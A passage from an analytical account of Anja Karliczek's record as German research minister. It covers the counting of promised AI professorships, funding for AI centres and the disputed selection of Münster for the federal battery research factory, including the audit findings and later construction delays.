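The professorships were the promise in the strategy that was easiest to check and most closely tied to Karliczek. They were also largely outside her control, since she could pay for posts but not create or fill them. Even so, the government told the Greens in February 2019 that it had not agreed the strategy with the Länder and would begin talks with them shortly.

It was also unclear what counted as an AI professorship. Two days after Karliczek's speech, three professors at the Technical University of Darmstadt pointed out that the strategy contained no definition. In *Was ist eine Professur für Künstliche Intelligenz?*, Kersting, Peters and Rothkopf (2019) proposed judging candidates by where they publish, a test that appointment panels often use. In their view, an AI professor's work should appear at the general AI conferences and in the general AI journals,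 where it competes with work from every branch of the field. Someone who publishes only in the outlets of one branch would be a professor of "AI for X", and the panel should check how much the work has to do with AI. They warned against simply counting papers or citations.

Their test is debatable, since much of the recent progress in AI came from machine learning, a branch with its own leading conferences, but the ministry had no test at all. In November 2018 it had said that there were no statistics on AI chairs because AI is only a part of computer science. When the AfD, a far-right opposition party, asked the following spring which fields the new posts would cover, the government replied that the universities decide that (full reply in Bundesregierung, *Stand der Dinge bei der Schaffung von 100 zusätzlich neuen Professuren*, 2019). This is legally correct, but it also left the ministry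 free to count the posts generously later.

It was also unclear who would fill the new posts. The industry association Bitkom published the most detailed warning, *KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, in which Huber, Huth and Alsabah (2020) counted about 200 AI professors at German universities. Bavaria wanted to create another 100 posts, so the federal and Bavarian programmes together would double the number. Yet 15 existing AI chairs were already vacant and hard to fill at the end of 2018, according to Jan Peters, one of the Darmstadt three. An appointment takes at least a year even when all goes well, and American technology companies could offer more money and often more freedom. Huber and colleagues expected many of the new posts to go to people who were already professors in Germany, which would leave their old chairs empty without adding to the number of professors in the country.

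The government said it was confident of finding good people. Its main tool for recruiting them was the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, an award of up to €5 million that brings leading researchers to Germany from abroad. The ministry planned up to 30 Humboldt Professorships for AI by 2024. The other 70 AI professorships were to come from the research centres and from programmes the ministry had yet to work out with the Länder.

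Progress in filling the posts was slow. When the AfD asked in May 2019 how many had been filled, the government replied only that it was preparing measures. In November the government reported in its first-year review, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, that it had advertised the 30 Humboldt posts. By mid-2020 two of these had been awarded. One of them went to a researcher who had won an ordinary Humboldt professorship before the strategy came out, and the foundation later moved that award into the new AI category.

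On 8 September 2020 Karliczek told the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on AI that 28 professorships had been filled. The newsletter Tagesspiegel Background looked into the figure, and the AfD submitted another set of written questions based on the newsletter's findings. The government's answer, *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*, confirmed that 15 of the 28 came from the tenure-track programme, a scheme for 1,000 junior professorships in all subjects that the federal government and the Länder had agreed in 2016. The AfD also objected that some of the other 13 had little to do with AI, citing a chair in civil and technology law at Berlin's Humboldt University.

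The government replied that it had funded AI for many years, that the strategy was a framework for old and new programmes, and that leaving out the successful older ones would distort the picture. But the strategy had promised *additional* professorships, and posts from a programme two years older than the strategy are not additional in any ordinary sense, though it would be fair to include them in a figure for total AI funding. On a strict count, Karliczek had at most 13 after almost two years, some of which the Länder had set up. The AfD was wrong, however, to accuse the government of having ruled out tenure-track posts in 2019. The government had ruled them out only for the Humboldt professorships and had left the rest open.

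The pace picked up in her last year. The Humboldt Foundation approved nine AI professorships in 2021, according to its *Jahresbericht 2021*, although winners still have to negotiate with their university after the award, and some never take up the post. According to ScaDS.AI's *AI Professorships*, the centre in Dresden and Leipzig aimed to create up to 12 AI professorships and two Humboldt posts as its share of the 100. It is unclear how many of the 100 existed when Karliczek left office.

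### The research centres and the extra money

She had more lasting success with the research centres. An international panel approved their expansion plans in June 2019, and the government decided to double their project funding by 2022. But project funding is temporary, and a centre that cannot promise jobs beyond the next grant will struggle to attract good people. On 13 November 2020 the federal government and five Länder agreed to fund five university-based centres permanently. From July 2022 the centres were to receive €100 million a year, half of it federal, according to the science news service idw. The federal half is about twice what the ministry had budgeted for them in 2020.

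Karliczek had set up a coordination unit for the centres, but they did not always work together as she had hoped. Katharina Morik, a computer scientist in Dortmund, told VDE dialog (2022), the magazine of the electrical engineers' association, that the centres were competing with each other and with places like Cambridge for the same few experts. Morik called this a dilemma, because a centre needs good people to attract good people.

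In December 2020 the cabinet updated the strategy to give more weight to fighting pandemics, protecting the climate and cooperating within Europe. It also raised total funding to €5 billion by 2025, which addressed some of the complaints of 2018. The additional €2 billion came from the stimulus package that the coalition had agreed during the pandemic in response to the economic crisis.

One of the last AI programmes of her term was for teaching. On 1 December 2021, a week before she left office, GWK (2021) announced that projects on AI in higher education had begun at 81 institutions. The projects were meant to train more AI specialists and help universities use AI themselves. The federal government and the Länder planned to spend €33 million a year on the programme from 2022 to 2024, 90 per cent of it federal money. The universities drew €37 million in 2022, including some spending postponed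 from 2021, but only €24 million in 2023, according to figures published by the Deutscher Bundestag.

No independent audit of the AI Strategy as a whole appears to exist, but the Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) has covered related subjects in two reports. *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2025) is about putting public services online. Its main advice is that the government should manage by results, which the Greens and the FDP had asked for in AI policy seven years earlier. *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025), on the research ministry's budget, discusses a group of budget lines that includes the one Karliczek had used to fund the AI centres. The ministry now classes this spending as protection of the state's computer systems, which can allow the government to borrow more, but the auditors doubt that it qualifies.

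## The battery research factory in Münster: competing accounts of the decision

### How Münster was chosen

On 15 December 2018 Karliczek approved a plan for a battery research factory, a centre where companies and researchers could test new ways of making battery cells at close to industrial scale. Asian manufacturers dominated the market, and the federal government wanted German firms to catch up. It would pay about €500 million, Fraunhofer would build and run the centre, and the German states would compete to host it by offering land and a building.

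The ministry set up a founding commission, drawn mainly from industry, to recommend a site. The government later gave the dates of the selection process in written answers to the FDP (*Entscheidungsfindung für Münster als Standort für die Batterieforschung*, Bundesregierung, 2019) and to the Greens (Bundesregierung, 2019). The commission first met on 11 February 2019. On 18 March Fraunhofer invited research groups in eight cities, including Münster, to bid. By the deadline of 22 May it had six bids, from Augsburg, Itzehoe, Münster, Salzgitter, Ulm and a site near Dresden. Expertise and industrial partners each counted for 30 per cent of the assessment, and speed and the Land's financial contribution for 20 per cent each.

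The commission met for an hour and a half on the morning of 25 June. Because some members had conflicts of interest, it named Augsburg, Münster, Salzgitter and Ulm as suitable but did not recommend one of them. Around midday Fraunhofer telephoned the ministry to say that Münster, Salzgitter and Ulm were equally good. That afternoon the ministry's officials applied more detailed criteria, including the benefit to the economy and an "ecological approach", and chose Münster. A state secretary told Karliczek that evening. The economy ministry agreed by email on 27 June, and Karliczek announced the result the next day.

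Münster borders Karliczek's constituency but is not part of it. However, the bid included a second site inside her constituency, a centre for reusing and recycling battery cells on former colliery land in Ibbenbüren, about 50 kilometres from Münster. Ibbenbüren's coal mine had closed in 2018, ending its last 750 jobs. The government later stressed that all the federal money was going to Münster and to Aachen, whose technical university was a partner in the bid. Karliczek's constituency would therefore receive none of the €500 million, but it still stood to gain if Münster won.

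### The case that politics beat merit

The premiers of Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Lower Saxony wrote to Merkel on 1 July, complaining that the decision had been political rather than purely scientific. Winfried Kretschmann of Baden-Württemberg called it a "grave mistake for the entire republic", as quoted in Physics World's *New €500m German battery institute hit by 'scandal' over site decision*. Bodo Ramelow of Thuringia sent his own letter a day later. The three premiers had all backed losing bids, but party rivalry alone does not explain their complaint, since Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, led the CDU's sister party and Lower Saxony's was a Social Democrat.

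The most awkward document for the ministry is Fraunhofer's assessment of the bids, in which Münster came fourth. FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information platform, has published the undated assessment.

| Bid | Score | When the bidder promised a building |
|---|---|---|
| Ulm | 86% | At once, with an extension by December 2021 |
| Salzgitter | 84% | Existing building by December 2020, new one by January 2021 |
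| Augsburg | 80% | May 2020 |
| Münster/Ibbenbüren | 78% | February 2022, with temporary premises until then |
| Großröhrsdorf, near Dresden | 75% | Within 12 months, but short of office space |
| Itzehoe | 74% | November 2022, with rented premises until then |

Fraunhofer praised Münster's researchers, its letters of support from 77 companies and other bodies, and its recycling plan, which it thought unique. It marked the bid down because Aachen's production experts were far away and the temporary premises were too small and too divided for large machines. Ulm offered binding orders for €53.3 million worth of cells and a modern building next to existing battery institutes, although the building had only about half the production space required. Two days before the commission's last meeting, one member sent both ministries a paper proposing Ulm. The paper was unsigned, but a manager at Thyssen-Krupp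 was due to sign it, and the ministry treated it as a personal opinion.

The government told the FDP in August 2019 that Fraunhofer could not clearly rank the sites using the original criteria. Fraunhofer's percentages do give a ranking, though the two-point gap between Ulm and Salzgitter means little.

The Left Party objected that Münster had moved up a place each time the criteria changed, and that this created an appearance of bias that nobody could dispel. It compared the process to a tender for apples in which one supplier offers red ones and another green, and the buyer changes the result by deciding afterwards that the apples must be red.

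The ecological criterion is the hardest of the changes to defend. Recycling set Münster's bid apart, so the criterion probably favoured the part of the bid based in the minister's constituency. There are good reasons to want recyclable batteries, but the other bidders had submitted their plans a month earlier and could not have written them with this criterion in mind.

### The ministry's defence

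The ministry maintained that Karliczek had started the competition and then stayed out of it. Officials telephoned her as soon as the bid from North Rhine-Westphalia arrived on 22 May, and she withdrew because of its link to her constituency. *Karliczek stellt sich kritischen Fragen zur Forschungsfertigung* (Lütkehaus, 2019) reported that she denied before the research committee in July 2019 that this link had influenced the choice. In April 2020 the ministry released most of its files on the selection under freedom of information law (BMBF, 2020), which it would have had good reason to resist if it had clear interference to hide.

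Her withdrawal was only partial. Officials had told her on 12 March which cities Fraunhofer would invite, so she had known for ten weeks that Münster might bid. They briefed her again on 25 June, after the commission's meeting and before the decision. None of this shows that she interfered, but the people who made the decision worked for her, so she could not expect rivals to regard it as independent.

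The government later said that the research and economy ministries had made the decision together. A joint decision would have been a better safeguard, but the government had earlier described a smaller role for the economy ministry. An official from that ministry chaired the commission's last meeting. The ministry then checked whether Münster suited its plans for battery production and confirmed its support two days after the research ministry had chosen. The government explained that the research ministry had to make the final decision because the money came from its budget.

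The ministry had a better defence on merit than its critics allowed. Officials told the research committee that they had corrected factual errors in Fraunhofer's scoring. Fraunhofer's table had left out Aachen's production expertise, although Aachen was a joint applicant, and had counted chambers of commerce as industrial partners. Its list of expertise within 200 kilometres included institutes in Ulm and Karlsruhe but missed others in Augsburg, Bayreuth and Salzgitter. Only eight points separated Ulm from Münster, so corrections like these could have changed the order. But Fraunhofer's written assessment mentioned Aachen's expertise and counted Aachen's distance from Münster against the bid, so how much weight Aachen deserved was partly a matter of judgement.

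The government's reply to the Left was weaker. It said that it had only made the criteria more precise, at Fraunhofer's request, and that Münster's rise was logical because Münster had won in the end, which assumes what the Left was questioning.

### What the auditors found and did not find

The Federal Court of Audit reported on the selection in September 2020, and the research committee discussed its findings with the government on 7 October. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021) records that discussion and how each group interpreted the findings.

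The auditors found many procedural defects and incomplete files, and wrote that the ministry had at many points appeared to focus on Münster. Committee members added that the criteria had been vague and hard to check, and had then changed during the competition, and that there were no minutes of the commission's last meeting. They also said North Rhine-Westphalia had learned things about the building requirements that the other bidders had not. The government admitted that this was a mistake but said it had made no difference, since every bidder met the requirement. The FDP replied that the issue was equal opportunity, and asked what would count as a disadvantage if this did not.

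The auditors also criticised the ministry for dealing with conflicts of interest too late. In 2019 the government had said that when the ministry picked the commission, nobody could have known which companies would join which bid. But bidders needed promises from battery and car companies to score well, and the ministry had recruited the commission from those industries. According to the Social Democrats, Fraunhofer had warned that it had a conflict of interest, but ran the competition because a head of department in the ministry refused to take it on.

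In May 2019 the ministry reminded the commission's members of the usual rule that anyone with an interest stays out of the discussion. The ministry stopped working with the commission after members broke the rule at the last meeting. The Social Democrats asked why the ministry had not used an international panel, as Helmholtz generally does. The government answered that battery research is such a small field that foreign industry experts would have learned too much about German plans. That is a fair reason not to invite foreign manufacturers, but it does not rule out academics from abroad.

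The auditors did not find that Karliczek had steered the decision. The government told the committee that the auditors had confirmed her withdrawal, found no political influence and not questioned the choice of Münster itself. The government was defending its own conduct, so the Social Democrats' view carries more weight. Although they governed with her party, they called the procedure amateurish and the report shocking. They still believed she had not personally directed the choice towards Münster.

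The gaps in the files limit how far this supports her. Officials had written up some conversations with other Länder only later. The government also told the committee that officials had taken the decision in line with what Wolf-Dieter Lukas, the senior official responsible, had discussed with the minister and the then state secretary. This is hard to reconcile with the government's 2019 statement that she had no influence, although it may refer only to the briefing she received that evening.

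The Greens instead argued that she should have asked what had gone wrong before presenting the result. An internal note had warned before the announcement that the commission had not done its job and that Fraunhofer's scoring was unusable, and had said that the ministry could reopen the competition. The government replied that she knew about the conflicts of interest but not how serious they were, and that the paper she received had only proposed a press conference. By then she had good reason to stay out of choosing between the cities, but she could still have asked whether the procedure was sound.

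### Consequences in Berlin

On 16 September 2020 the Bundestag's budget committee criticised the search for a site, as proposed by the Social Democrats and Karliczek's own group, the CDU/CSU. The FDP went further in a motion, asking what political responsibility she would accept, whether the official in charge would face disciplinary action, and why the ministry would not run the competition again. On 7 October the coalition parties voted the motion down in the research committee, against all four opposition groups.

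Karliczek accepted full responsibility for the faults in the procedure but kept the decision. The government argued that Münster and Aachen still had the best plan and that a new competition would take too long. The Greens found this inconsistent, since speed had been Münster's greatest weakness. Lukas, who had made the decision, according to the government, had become a state secretary by then.

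The ministry changed its rules so that its internal auditors, who had previously checked only finished procedures, had to accompany every procedure worth €100 million or more from the start. Heads of department became responsible for supervising procedures above €20 million. Staff also received guidance on keeping records and handling conflicts of interest. The AfD asked why nobody had thought of this before spending €500 million, and the government answered that nothing like it had happened before.

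The losing cities received money too. In September 2019 the government told the Greens that it planned no "compensation payments". A year later the FDP read out emails in which officials proposed €40 million for Ulm and €25 million for Augsburg. A state secretary had replied ten minutes later that they should try to make it €50 million each. The government said that research clusters in other cities had always been part of its battery plan and that Ulm's work was expensive. The clusters may always have been part of the plan, but the emails suggest that officials did not base the amounts on what the research would cost.

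### Delays, cuts and the first cell

Fraunhofer received the first grant in October 2019. In October 2020 the government still expected the centre to start work by mid-2022. In March 2021 the press reported a letter in which Fritz Klocke, the head of the centre, warned that the main building would not be ready until early 2026 and that research on near-industrial production would hardly be possible before 2027.

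The ministry rejected this account. In *Planung und Bau der Forschungsfertigung Batteriezelle am Standort Münster* (Bundesregierung, 2021), it told the Greens that the project was on schedule and would be finished in 2025, a year early. It was comparing 2025 with the date planned for the last extension, which it had now merged with the main building. The usable area would grow from 15,000 to 23,000 square metres, and North Rhine-Westphalia would pay €180 million for land and buildings instead of €100 million. The federal government had spent only about €14 million on the project by the end of 2020.

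The first, smaller building opened on 30 April 2024, more than two years after Karliczek left office (Fraunhofer IPA, *Planungsexpertise für die Batteriezellfabrik der Zukunft*, 2024). It has about 6,450 square metres of research space, and her successor, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, confirmed at the opening that the federal contribution would still be up to €500 million (heise online, *Germany's Ministry opens first phase of "Battery Cell Research Production"*).

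By then the government had cut other battery research heavily, after the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of its borrowing plans in November 2023. Science Media Center's *Droht der deutschen Batterieforschung der Abstieg* (2024), a press briefing with Martin Winter, who had led Münster's bid, covered the effect on battery research. The Münster centre was funded from the ministry's regular budget, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, and this probably helped to protect it. Critics of the cuts told the Bundestag in a written statement that the ministry was no longer funding new projects and that modern equipment in Braunschweig, Karlsruhe and Munich could stand idle. Researchers in all three cities had supported losing bids in 2019. The cuts therefore made the choice of Münster matter more than it had at the time, when the ministry could still offer the other cities money.

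The centre announced its first working lithium-ion cell in December 2025 (Fraunhofer FFB's *Bär*, 2025). In July 2026 it held the topping-out ceremony for its second, larger building (*Richtfest für zweite Phase der Forschungsfertigung Batteriezelle*, 2026). Under the ministry's 2021 timetable, that building should have been fully equipped by mid-2025. Klocke's warning, which the ministry had dismissed, now appears to have slightly underestimated the delay.
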